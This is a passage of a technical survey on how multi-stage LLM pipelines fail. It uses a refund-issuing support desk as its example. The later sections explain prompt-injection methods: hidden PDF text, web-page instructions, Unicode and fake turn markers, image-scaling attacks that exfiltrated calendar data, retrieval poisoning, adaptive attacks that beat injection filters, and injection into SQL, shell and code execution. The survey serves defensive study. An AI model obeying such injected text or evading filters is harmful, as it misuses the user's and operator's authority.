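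High sensitivities can also mislead, because a later stage may vary on its own. Nilayam and Nayak also tested a public question-answering pipeline that searches twice, and changes in its first query appeared to be amplified 3.2 times in the second. But the second query differed by 0.280 on average even when the first had not changed, compared with 0.312 across all pairs. Most of the amplification seems to be the second model call's own variation divided by a small upstream change. System P's rewriter edge doesn't have this problem, because discovery results changed in nearly every pair with different queries and almost never when the queries were the same.

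To find the rewriter's bifurcation threshold, the smallest change in its output that sends the pipeline down a different path, the researchers swapped in different versions of its prompt. The pipeline took a different path in 37.5% of these pairs, about three times the natural rate. Part of that increase may come from the inputs, 115 messages chosen because the pipeline had nearly taken another path on them. The researchers saw no change of path when the rewriter's output moved by less than about 0.25, but this is only an upper bound on the threshold, because most of their prompt changes moved the output by around 0.7 and few by less than 0.4. In their own example of a path change, the rewriter's output moved by about 0.225 and the search results by 0.367. The planner's output moved by only 0.01 overall, too little to notice from general similarity alone, but one of its fields switched category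 and the pipeline took another branch.

These measurements led the team to simplify System Q by removing its reranker, a model call that reordered search results. The reranker's output had varied more than any other stage's, but the next stage absorbed most of that variation. The team reports that answers became better and more consistent, though it gives no figures.

### Losing part of the problem at a handover

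A pipeline can also give the same wrong answer every time because one stage drops something that a later stage needs. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, measured how much accuracy this costs. They gave 21 open-weight models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, mathematics problems to solve through a chain of separate calls. In the strict version, each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. In the full version, each stage also saw the original problem. The model, the stages, their instructions and the limit on output length were identical. The "decomposition tax" is the difference in accuracy:

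$$\text{tax} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{full}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{strict}}$$

The largest drop in accuracy from the full pipeline to the strict one was 40.5 points, for Google's Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. The model solved 55.5% of 200 problems with the full pipeline and 15.0% with the strict one. The first of the four stages had to list the numerical quantities and the question. The newer Gemma 4 12B still lost 37 points. Of the 20 models that ran the same four-stage pipeline, 17 did clearly worse with the strict version on MATH-500, and 16 did clearly worse on GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems with awkward numbers.

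A single call to Gemma 3 12B solved 79.5% of the problems. The strict pipeline solved fewer, and showing every stage the problem again recovered about 63% of that loss, which was also the median recovery across all the cases with a sizeable gap. Keeping the work in one call therefore worked best for these problems, but a support desk often has to split it up because it needs to search files and call a payment service between model calls.

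Bu and colleagues tested whether the full version did better only because longer prompts gave the model more to compute with. They replaced all but at most one of the problem's words with blanks, keeping the layout and word count. This placebo carried at least 60% of the extra tokens, and accuracy changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points on the three models tested. That is good evidence that the missing content matters, but they ran the placebo only on GSM-Hard, so it doesn't directly cover the 40.5-point result. Nobody tested a strict pipeline with the same number of extra tokens for reasoning.

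The wording of one instruction made a surprisingly large difference. In a three-stage pipeline, the researchers varied what the first stage had to pass on and whether it wrote prose or a list. Gemma 3 12B's tax on MATH-500, in points, was:

| What the first stage had to keep | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| The quantities and the question | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| The same, plus every relationship between the quantities | 4.5 | 7.0 |

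Adding the relationships to the list cut the tax on all nine models tested on MATH-500 and on three of four on GSM-Hard. Without them, an accurate list of numbers can be useless. For the support desk, "two kettles, £69.98, refund requested" contains every figure in a complaint but omits that only one kettle is faulty. Some of the effect may be specific to the phrase "numerical quantities", which perhaps encourages a model to drop everything else. When the researchers reworded this pipeline without mathematical vocabulary, the tax of the bare list fell by 11.5 to 35 points on each of the seven models that had one.

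If only one stage can see the problem again, it should be one after the handover that lost information. In a pipeline with one careless handover, showing the problem to the stage after the handover worked better than showing it to the stage before, on all seven models and both benchmarks. For Gemma 3 12B on MATH-500, showing it to the stage after recovered 23.5 of a possible 25 points, while showing it to the stage before lowered the score by 2.5 points. The equivalent repair in the support desk would give the main model call the customer's email along with the summary. That call issues refunds, so letting it see the customer's raw text is a drawback if the text is hostile.

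Bu and colleagues also tried to predict which stages would do worse when a handover left information out. They expected a stage to suffer if it could output only the expression to compute, but not if it could reason step by step and so work out what was missing. Before running two new pipelines, they sealed seven predictions and the rule for judging them. Four of the predictions tested this theory against a simpler one based only on how much the handover condensed the information. Their theory failed three of these four tests, and the fourth was void.

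In one of the new pipelines, the stage that could reason gained more from seeing the original problem than the stage that could output only expressions. This was the reverse of the expected order, and it held on all four models. On Gemma 3 12B, the gains were 46 and 9 points. A likely explanation is that losing the original problem hurts most at the stage that does the solving, and that reasoning can't recover missing facts. But the solving stage was also the one with room to reason, so this pipeline can't separate the effects of the two. Builders therefore can't tell from the prompts alone which stage needs repair, and have to test stages one at a time.

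The 40-point loss in accuracy probably won't be the same size in other work. The loss was smaller in all four comparisons on a letter-manipulation task, though these involved only two models. Bu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which accuracy fell by only 3.8 points when a model answered questions in separate contexts instead of one shared context. Their strict pipeline is unusually severe, because each stage loses the earlier stages' outputs as well as the problem. The researchers also originally registered their plan for a different main claim, which they later withdrew. Still, a 40-point difference across 200 paired problems is far too large to be chance.

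### False figures that become part of the story

A stage can also add something false. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) followed wrong numbers through a chain of four model calls that wrote financial reports. A researcher call extracted figures from company filings, an analyst computed ratios and changes, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the result for internal consistency. Only the researcher saw the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the researcher's output across 140 questions, mostly by shifting amounts by 15% to 40%.

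In their example, Boeing's costs are falsely given as 71.2 billion dollars instead of 63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a rise in costs from the false figure, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain trouble, and the reviewer approves a well-argued report. By then, the report contains several other claims that are derived from the false figure and agree with it.

Two kinds of check found fewer errors at later stages. GPT-4o, judging plausibility without sources, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the final report. A simple program that compared numbers with the correct values found 91.9% at the start and 67.1% at the end. Both checks missed the same 23.7% of the errors in the final report. Some of this decline may have occurred because errors dropped out along the way. In a separate run without checks, using a different model, 60.7% of the planted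 errors were still in the final report.

That separate run was part of the experiment behind the paper's main claim, that checking only at the end comes too late. Singh and Pawar compared three versions of the pipeline:

| Version | Errors surviving in the final report | Reports with no planted error left |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| One check at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| A check after each of the first three stages | 16.2% | 68.6% |

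The check at the end, shown in the second row, could find errors but could not correct them or stop the report from going out, so its survival rate was always going to be close to that of the version with no checks. The comparison shows that a check has to be able to change or stop the output, but not where the check should be. In the earlier experiment, a number-matching check at the end still found two thirds of the errors, so one that could hold back a report might be very useful.

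Singh and Pawar also base their argument on escape rates, the shares of errors that got past each of the three checks. These were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and they conclude that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery once they are part of the narrative. But the rates come from the version with all three checks, and seem to be out of all 346 errors, including those that earlier checks had removed. Only 24.6% of the errors were still in the text when it reached the third check (the match with the first escape rate is a coincidence). That check caught 10.7% of the original total, or about 43% of the errors that reached it, so its escape rate was closer to 57% than to 89%.

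The paper's formula for survival multiplies the three escape rates, as QUIVER multiplies sensitivities:

$$0.246 \times 0.483 \times 0.893 \approx 0.106$$

This multiplication predicts that 10.6% of errors would survive, but the measured rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to numbers that the checks missed because their format had changed, such as "71.2B" for "71.2 billion". The multiplication also assumes that the checks miss errors independently of one another. But the first check alone caught 75.4% and all three together caught only 76.9%, so most errors that got past the first check also got past the others.

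The evidence supports checking early, and the first check was clearly the most valuable. It also helped that these checks had the right answers to compare against. A support desk has no list of correct answers for next week's complaints, but it does have its own order records. Even with these answers, in 87 of the 266 cases where a check intervened, the next model call left out the wrong number but didn't use the correction, which left a gap in the report. The average quality score was 3.93 out of 5, against 4.44 with one check at the end, although the model that gave these scores had no information about which figures were true.

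### Software faults at the joins

Many failures between stages have nothing to do with a model's reasoning. In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) examined 100 open-source applications that combined a language model with a searchable database. They found 546 integration faults, in which each part works as specified but the parts fail together, and sorted them into 18 patterns under four causes. The table shows the number of applications affected, out of 100 unless another total is given.

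| Cause | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Unsystematic prompts and queries | Unclear context in the prompt (77), imprecise retrieval (45) |
| Misunderstood interfaces | Prompt over the context limit (85), no check on input format (83), unnecessary output (36), incompatible output format (26), badly divided documents (22), poor conversion of text for search (15), conflicting database entries (8), lost connections (11 of 13) |
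| Ignoring what the software needs | Poor handling of conversation history (44), missing restrictions in the prompt (14), poor error handling (10), no final output (21 of 24) |
| Weak system management | Inefficient memory use (23), competition for computing resources (12 of 13), stages running at mismatched speeds (10 of 13), privacy violations (10 of 19) |

Over three quarters of the applications had more than three of these fault patterns. The code dates from May 2024, and the researchers picked the projects by hand from search results, so the counts are weak evidence of how common each fault pattern is today. The patterns are more useful as a list of things to test.

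Format problems can begin before the model reads anything. A PDF chatbot in the study treated scanned documents as empty files because nothing converted the images to text. If the kettle invoice were a scan and the support desk had no character recognition, the main model call would decide the refund without the invoice's text. Another application crashed on a text file because it assumed the wrong character encoding. A crash is better than silently losing the text because somebody notices it.

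A pipeline can also lose or damage information when it passes data to or from the database. FastGPT, a question-answering program, cut documents into pieces after a fixed number of characters, so it could split a table and later retrieve a row of prices without its column headings. Another program indexed documents only by topic labels, so a new document overwrote an earlier one with the same labels.

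Context length causes failures that are harder to notice. A model can process only a limited number of tokens in one call, and when the instructions, history and documents exceed that limit, the application may cut the text. One chatbot pasted in everything it extracted from a PDF, so even a short book exceeded the limit. Shao and colleagues showed its answers to 50 volunteers, who were dissatisfied with about 63% of them. Current models have much longer limits, but a pipeline that keeps appending old tickets and earlier replies will eventually reach any limit. In the support desk, the cut could remove the policy sentence that excludes the customer's case.

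The ordinary code that receives a model's output expects a particular format. The finance module of a program called h2oGPT needed JSON, but its model sometimes wrote the same information in a different notation, so the decoder failed. Shao and colleagues also saw output that decoded properly but had missing fields or badly formed values, such as a timestamp in the wrong format.

An error message from such a failure may point to the wrong place. Tan, He and colleagues collected 146 of these faults from real projects for *LIDL* (2026), a tool that searches for them. In one, the error appeared in the request to the model provider, but the fault was in other code that added a field for tool results even when there were none. In another, a user asked an assistant "what can you do?" and it started a web search, because its prompt required the model to choose a specialist agent and gave no option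 to answer directly. The program ran as written and didn't crash. Tan and colleagues cite a study of 1,026 faults in which 31.8% caused crashes and 30.7% caused wrong behaviour, so a team that looks only at crash reports could miss a large share.

### Valid JSON with the wrong refund

Suppose the customer's invoice lists a kettle at £34.99 and a toaster at £29.99, for a total of £64.98, and only the kettle is faulty. The main model call produces this:

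`{"order": 48213, "amount": 64.98, "currency": "GBP"}`

The parsing stage detects no error. The text is valid JSON and fits the schema, the developer's description of which fields must be present and what type of value each can hold. The order number exists, and the amount is positive and no more than the customer paid. The payment service therefore refunds nearly twice the right sum.

Any of the mechanisms above could have caused this. The summary may have included the invoice total but omitted that only one item was faulty. Character recognition may have missed a line of the scan. Or an earlier call may have produced the false statement that the customer returned both items, and the main call may have calculated the total correctly from it.

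Many model services can restrict the decoder to tokens that keep the output within a schema. This prevents failures like h2oGPT's, but it doesn't ensure that the values are true, and it may even hide a problem. If the schema requires an order number and the customer gave none, the model still has to fill the field, and an invented number looks the same as a real one.

The program must compare the amount with the price of the item in the complaint to catch the wrong refund, but the JSON above doesn't include the item. A better schema would have fields for the order number and the item, so that ordinary code could look up the price in the order database. The model would then never write an amount, though it could still name the toaster by mistake.

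## Attacks on pre-processing and retrieved documents

That wrong refund happened without an attacker, but an attacker can try to cause the same result deliberately by targeting the stages that prepare text for the main model call.

A member of staff who opens the kettle invoice sees the rendered page. A security filter might check the raw file, or the text that one program extracts from it. The model receives text that another program extracted, and further stages may have cleaned, shortened or split that text first. These versions may not contain the same words, so an attacker can look for a way to put an instruction into the model's version that is absent from the version a person or a filter checks.

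If a filter checks an input $x$ and a later stage changes it to $T(x)$ before the model call, the check gives little assurance about the text the model receives. An attacker needs an $x$ that looks harmless but becomes harmful when transformed. Programmers have long had this problem when two parsers interpret the same file differently. LLM pipelines tend to have more of these transformations than other software, and because models act on ordinary prose, the hidden attack doesn't have to be code.

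### Text extraction from documents

A PDF stores characters along with a position, size and colour for each. A typical extraction program collects the characters and discards the rest, so white text on a white page comes out identical to the body text. Files also contain words that never appear on the page. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists metadata, comments, hidden layers and revision history among the places a document parser has to check. Extraction can also create sentences by accident, for example by reading straight across two columns.

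Some models are much more likely than others to follow such text. In *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) uploaded Word documents, each with one instruction in the middle, to seven commercial services and asked for a summary. The four instructions were to refuse the task, output an unrelated sentence, send the user to another website, and call the document worthless. ChatGPT 4o and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored all four. Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi followed all four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash followed two and Perplexity one. The test was small, and Kimi's responses varied across identical attempts. The instructions were in ordinary type that a careful reader could have found, but the results probably apply to white type too, because a model that receives only extracted text can't tell the two apart.

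*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) reports 3,000 trials in which five models turned invented industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and customs manifests, into structured records. Injected instructions placed at random positions inside the source document succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for those at the end of the prompt. Across both positions, the success rate was 84% to 90% for three small open-weight models, 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model (the paper gives two different version numbers for it).

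Claude followed none of the instructions to override its task, but it followed 45% of those to change a true fact to a false one. GPT-4o followed all of the second type. False corrections probably worked better because an honest supplier might also ask for a correction. Neither a model nor a filter could tell that an invoice line "correcting" the price of the kettle was an attack without checking the order records.

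### Instructions on public web pages

Web pages have even more places for text that people don't see, including comments in the page's code and HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such places already contain instructions for models. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. After reviewers excluded matches such as tutorials about prompt injection, 15,387 validated instances remained, on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts. Many differed only in a word or a number, so the researchers reduced them to 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of the instances.

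These figures count instructions that were present, whether or not any model followed them. Of these, 78.4% were in content from the site's own operator, so many aren't attacks in the usual sense. An instance can have several objectives, so the rows below add up to more than the total.

| Objective | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Output random numbers or repeat something endlessly |
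| Protecting data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't train on or reuse personal or copyrighted material |
| Identifying bots | 3,096 | 245 | Include a telltale word in a form or reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task for another with no obvious purpose |
| Manipulating reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product, a source or a job candidate |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or other secrets |

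The most dangerous requests were rare, and they mainly targeted customer support systems that read web pages. Thirteen tried to steal data, and another 157, counted under disruption, tried to run database or system commands.

In the web crawl alone, instructions appeared on about eight pages per million. Most of the 2,042 hosts came from Censys and Shodan, where the researchers searched directly for suspicious phrases, so the host count can't be turned into a rate. About half the hosts (1,018) had the same template, which more likely came from one operator or one piece of software than from a thousand separate decisions. But the search missed instructions in other languages, in images or in unusual wording, as well as sites that send different pages to AI agents. It also favoured crude attempts. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of instances tried to replace the model's task, but this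 is partly because they searched for phrases that do this, and a subtle false correction would not have matched.

About 87% of the instances were invisible to a person using a browser. Of these, 10,779 were in places that browsers never display, and 2,703 were in the body of a page but obscured, for instance by tiny type or an overlapping element. The second figure may be too high, because the researchers counted text as obscured if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, and grey text below that ratio is often readable.

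Khodayari and colleagues tested how often models comply with 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received four versions of each page, for 5,200 runs in all.

| Version of the page | Instruction followed | Run failed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

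Small models followed 8.0% of the instructions in plain text. The researchers argue that markup helps a model recognise concealed text, and that stripping the markup turns an instruction into ordinary content. Failed runs, mostly caused by pages too long for a model's context, complicate the comparison for HTML and raw responses. Runs with snapshots rarely failed, though, and the models still followed instructions in them less than a third as often as in plain text. Snapshots and plain text wouldn't normally include instructions from headers or comments, so some runs may have contained no instruction. The models also had no tools, so the experiment doesn't show how often an instruction would lead to an action. In six runs, a model pointed out the injected instruction and followed it anyway.

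### Unicode and tokens

Extracted text can still be interpreted in more than one way. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has several ways to write what looks like the same word. It includes full-width Latin letters for use alongside Chinese and Japanese, and Cyrillic letters that look identical to Latin ones. It also includes invisible characters, some of which correspond one-to-one to ordinary letters, so a string that looks empty can contain a whole sentence.

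Normalisation converts some of these variants to a standard form. A common version, NFKC, turns full-width letters into ordinary ones. If a filter searches for a suspicious phrase before normalisation, an attacker can get the phrase past it in full-width letters, which normalisation then converts back. Running the filter after normalisation prevents this, but NFKC doesn't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones. A keyword search would therefore still miss a word with one Cyrillic letter in it, though a large model could probably work out the word.

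Tokenisation adds another mismatch. A filter that is itself a small model usually has its own vocabulary, so it can split a sentence into different tokens than the main model does. An invisible character in the middle of a familiar word may cause the filter to split the word into fragments that were rare in its training data. The filter may also have a much shorter context limit, in which case the program has to truncate a long document or check it in pieces.

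Tokenisation can also let text in a document create a false instruction boundary. Chat models use reserved tokens to mark where the developer's text ends and the user's begins. If a program tokenises a document carelessly, text that spells out one of these markers can be converted into the real token, and the model then receives the rest of the document as if it came from someone else, such as the developer. Good tokenisation software can treat such text as ordinary characters, but developers have to set it to do so.

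Even an imitation turn marker can help an attacker. In one test in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the injected text gave a fake answer to the user's request and then appeared to start a new turn. This attack succeeded 95.0% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, compared with 71.4% for the same kind of injected request without the fake turn. The fake turn gave no advantage against GPT-4o.

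### Image resizing

With images, a person can look straight at the file and still miss the instruction. The software around a model often shrinks large pictures before the model call, and it computes each new pixel from one or more old ones. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, keeps one old pixel and ignores those around it. If a picture shrinks to a quarter of its width and height, only one pixel in sixteen matters, and someone who controls those pixels controls the small picture. A smoother method, bicubic interpolation, takes a weighted sum of sixteen old pixels:

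$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{16} w_i x_i$$

Because some weights $w_i$ are much larger than others, changing a few pixels $x_i$ can still change the result $y$ considerably.

*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes how researchers at Trail of Bits, a security company, used this to hide an instruction in a picture. They chose a picture with large dark areas and adjusted the high-weight pixels there, so that shrinking it turned the background red and left the letters of the instruction black. At full size, the letters had too little contrast to notice. Software libraries implement these scaling methods differently, so the researchers first identified each service's method by sending test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and studying the distortions.

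The attack worked on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface and Google Assistant, and on the AI service Genspark. In the most serious demonstration, a picture given to Google's command-line tool caused the tool to email the user's calendar data to the researchers. This also depended on a connected automation service whose default setting approved every tool call without asking the user. Trail of Bits published demonstrations but no success rates. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan (2025) claims an 84.5% success rate for an attack that adapts its images, compared with 32.1% for fixed images.

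Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured this in more detail in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They generated 300 textured scenes, such as foliage or woven cloth, with an instruction worked into the texture. An image counted as a success if a model couldn't report the instruction from the version 512 pixels wide but could after the image was shrunk. Average success across four commercial models was 58.75% at 64 pixels, 17.68% at 128 and 5.60% at 336. These figures measure whether a model could read the instruction when asked what it saw, which is easier to achieve than making it obey. When the researchers put the images in web pages for an AI agent to use, the images changed the agent's behaviour only about 4% of the time.

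So this version of the attack is weak unless the pipeline shrinks images drastically. This finding doesn't show that the Trail of Bits version is weak, because Zhao and colleagues did not tailor their images to each service's resizing method. The same fault may exist in other media. A later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extends it to audio conversion and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

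Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of resizing them, and showing users the exact version that the model receives. The size limit suits the support desk better than the preview, because nobody there watches each invoice go through. Zhao and colleagues propose a detector that checks whether an image gives consistent results at several sizes. It cut attack success from 61.4% to 24.3%. When the attacker had one round to adapt to the detector, it cut success from 42.5% to 15.0%. It rejected none of the matched clean images.

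### Splitting and ranking for retrieval

Splitting documents into passages for retrieval can strip an instruction of the context that shows it should not be followed. Suppose the retailer's staff manual warns about a scam and then quotes the fraudulent message. If the split falls between the warning and the quotation, retrieval can return the message alone, from a document that the pipeline treats as policy. An attacker can also write an instruction that spans two passages, so that a filter that checks each passage separately flags neither half. If prompt assembly then places the halves next to each other, the model receives the whole instruction.

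Retrieval poisoning means planting text so that the search will select it. The search ranks passages higher when they resemble the query, so an attacker can open a passage with the words of a typical complaint and follow them with a false policy or an instruction. The attacker doesn't need to know the customer's exact wording. Several near-copies of the passage could fill the search results and push out the real policy.

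The attack has to succeed twice:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{followed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If a planted passage is retrieved for 30% of kettle complaints and the model follows it in 10% of those cases, it affects 3% of the complaints. An experiment that puts the passage directly into the context measures only how often the model follows it, so it overstates the risk from passages that are rarely retrieved. But one planted passage can still affect many customers.

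The most useful precaution is probably to control what the search can return for a given purpose. The support desk could keep staff-approved policies in one index and customer tickets in another, and take refund rules only from the first. A hostile ticket could still mislead the model about a complaint's history, but the search would not return it as policy. This would not help if staff had approved a supplier's paragraph that contained the attacker's text.

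### Filters as another pre-processing stage

Many developers add a filter that removes or flags suspicious text before the main model call. A filter is also a transformation, and one that rewrites text creates another version of the input.

DataFilter is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B that receives the user's request and the untrusted data, and outputs the data without any injected instructions. Wang and colleagues trained it on about 19,000 ordinary examples, both clean and with simulated injections. Early versions sometimes continued a document in their own words after deleting an injection. The researchers corrected this by training the filter on documents that stopped abruptly, so that it learned to stop there too.

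They tested it on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks for an assistant with tools and 949 test cases; InjecAgent, which has about 1,000 simulated tool results; and 1,000 samples from SEP, a general instruction-following test. The table gives the highest success rate among the standard attacks in each test.

| Test set | Main model | No filter | With DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 42.5% | 1.2% |
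| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| SEP | GPT-4o | 35.9% | 3.4% |
| SEP | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 4.6% |

Wang and colleagues don't report a false positive rate for DataFilter. The closest measure is the share of AgentDojo tasks the assistant completed when there was no attack, which fell from 81.4% to 79.4%. An earlier version that didn't receive the user's request blocked every AgentDojo attack, but it did so by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including harmless text such as to-do list entries.

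PIShield flags suspicious data instead of rewriting it. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. PIShield takes the list $h$ for the last token at one layer and estimates the probability that the data contains an instruction:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on 10,000 clean and 10,000 contaminated examples. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average false positive rate of 0.5% over six clean test sets of question-answering and general tasks, two of them with long documents. Over eight sets of attacks, the filter missed 1.4% on average. The attack success rate may be lower than this miss rate, because the main model might ignore an injection that the filter missed.

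Even with a 0.5% false positive rate, most alarms can be false. If 10 of the support desk's 10,000 daily emails were attacks, the filter would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 50 legitimate emails, so five in six alarms would be false. It would probably do worse in practice, because PIShield checks the data for instructions without taking the user's task into account. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate instructions can trigger it, and almost every complaint contains one.

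Results also vary greatly with the test set. PromptArmor, which asks a language model to find injections, missed 45.9% of attacks in the PIShield tests. In Wang and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, 0.7% of attacks succeeded on average with PromptArmor in place. The first figure is a miss rate and the second is an attack success rate, and the two studies may have used different versions of PromptArmor. Still, a developer who had seen only one of the studies would have the wrong idea of what to expect.

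Filters generally look much safer when tested with fixed attacks than with attacks that adapt to them. Hand-written adaptive attacks, including some addressed to the filter itself, succeeded against DataFilter at most 1% of the time. But Wang and colleagues also used results from an automated attack that had information about the defence and repeatedly revised its wording with the help of a strong model. This attack succeeded in 83% of AgentDojo cases against DataFilter and in 93% to 99% against four other defences. Some of the successful injections were worded as a necessary step of the user's task.

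PIShield missed no more than 2% of adaptive attacks in Zou and colleagues' own test, which used one method and 100 rounds of optimisation. Withstanding attacks from other teams would be stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that the 83% is a worst case because it assumes detailed knowledge of the system. Someone who emails a hostile invoice usually gets little feedback to learn from. A filter is worth having against the crude instructions that make up most of the web study, but a developer shouldn't give the main model call more power because a filter screens its input.

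### Canonicalisation

Canonicalisation converts an input to one agreed form before both checking and use. If $c(x)$ is the agreed form, the filter checks $c(x)$ and the model receives exactly the same $c(x)$. This removes the gap between checking and use as long as no later stage changes the text again. The conversion should also be stable, so that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once:

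$$c(c(x)) = c(x)$$

Otherwise a second pass further down the pipeline could restore something that the first had disguised.

Bicakci proposes a pre-processing stage for grant applications that strips content that is neither visible nor part of the document's structure, removes invisible Unicode characters and looks for phrases that resemble instructions. It stores a hash, a short code that changes if the file does, for both the original and the converted version, and it logs suspicious content. An auditor can then check whether the conversion removed something that mattered. The log needs careful handling because it may preserve a hostile instruction for any model that later reads it. Bicakci describes the design but doesn't test it, so nobody knows how many attacks it would stop or how often it would damage an honest application.

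Converting documents to an agreed form would certainly lose information. Removing comments and revision history can hide the fact that a supplier changed a price. If the conversion drops the line through crossed-out text, an old price may look current. NFKC turns "5²" into "52", and the "1½ litres" on a kettle's label into "11⁄2 litres". Removing every invisible character would also damage Persian, which uses one of them to separate parts of words. The agreed form therefore has to suit the task, and the support desk should keep the original file for staff who handle disputes.

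A program also has to work out what text a person would see before it strips the formatting. Otherwise it can no longer tell which text was invisible, and it ends up with the plain-text version that models followed most often in the web study. One way to identify the visible text is to render each page as an image and run character recognition on it. This would drop white text but introduce recognition errors, and it might involve resizing the image.

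The support desk could extract text both directly from the PDF and from an image of the page, and hold the invoice for human review if the two versions differ by more than a few characters. This would catch most concealed text, though poor scans would cause some false alarms. It would not catch a false price in ordinary black type, because both versions would contain it.

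## When model output becomes a query, a command or an API call

A false price that gets past every check on the invoice can end up in the refund request. The attacker has only influenced text up to this point. The harm comes when the program sends the request to the payment service, which moves money.

Security engineers use the word "sink" for a place where text has an effect. Examples include the payment service's API, a database that runs queries, an interpreter that runs code and a function that fetches web pages. Most kinds of sink and their flaws are much older than language models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, go through eight classic web vulnerabilities and argue that the model usually gives attackers a new route to an existing flaw rather than creating the flaw. A developer who would never paste a customer's words into a database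 query may still run a query that a model wrote after reading those words.

### Queries, templates and shell commands

Suppose the retailer lets staff ask about orders in plain English, and a model turns each question into a database query. Parameterised queries can't protect this feature, because the model writes the whole query, not just the values in it.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an experiment by Pedro and colleagues on a chatbot built with LangChain, a popular framework for LLM applications. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table. An outsider could get the contents of the users table by asking for them in ordinary words, because the model would write a valid query and the application would run it. Telling the model not to delete or alter data was not a reliable defence, because injected instructions could override the rule.

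A template engine fills the gaps in a prewritten page or email and evaluates small expressions in the template. If an application inserts the model's reply as a value, any expressions in the reply stay ordinary text. If it passes the reply to the engine as the template itself, the server runs those expressions. In one documented case with Jinja2, a template engine for Python, an attacker could use this to run operating-system commands.

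Shell commands have a similar problem, because a command line can contain more than one command. In 2025 the security company Snyk reported this flaw in aws-mcp-server, a program that lets a model use Amazon's cloud through its command-line tool. The program often runs on a developer's own machine, where an attacker can't reach it directly, but the attacker can put an instruction in a file in a shared code repository. If the developer adds that file to a coding assistant's context and then asks for a list of stored files, the assistant may append the attacker's command to the tool call.

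### The confused deputy

The coding assistant in that example is a confused deputy, a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf. The term predates language models. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the traditional problem it is unclear whom the deputy is acting for, while with an LLM agent it is unclear what that person wanted, because the model can't reliably tell a user's request from instructions in a page it fetched for the user.

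The customer has no access to the payment service, but the support desk does, and its credentials work for every order. If a hostile invoice leads the main model call to request too large a refund, or a refund on someone else's order, the payment service receives a properly authenticated request from the desk and issues the refund, even though the parser and the payment service are both working as specified.

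A deputy can misuse its authority even without an injected instruction. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a publicly reported case in which a shop's chatbot looked up orders by number without checking whether the person asking had placed the order. The numbers had a fixed prefix and six digits, so a stranger could try one after another and collect other customers' email and delivery addresses. An injection filter would have helped little, because an honest customer would also ask "where is this order going?"

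Ordinary code can fix this by searching only the current customer's orders. If the model outputs another customer's order number, the lookup will fail. This is easy on a website where customers sign in, but harder for a desk that works by email, because an attacker can forge a sender's address. The desk would need other proof of identity before it disclosed or refunded anything.

### Remote code execution in LLM frameworks

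The most serious outcome at a sink is usually remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on the server. Many LLM frameworks made this easy for a while because they answered questions about data by prompting a model for Python code and running whatever it wrote.

Liu, Deng and colleagues published an early systematic study, *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, in October 2024. Their tool, LLMSmith, starts from functions that run code, such as Python's `exec`, and works backwards through the framework to the functions that application developers call. The researchers then checked by hand whether a prompt or a file could trigger each chain of calls. They found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, of which 19 allowed remote code execution (RCE) and one allowed reading and writing files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17. The findings received 13 entries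 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws.

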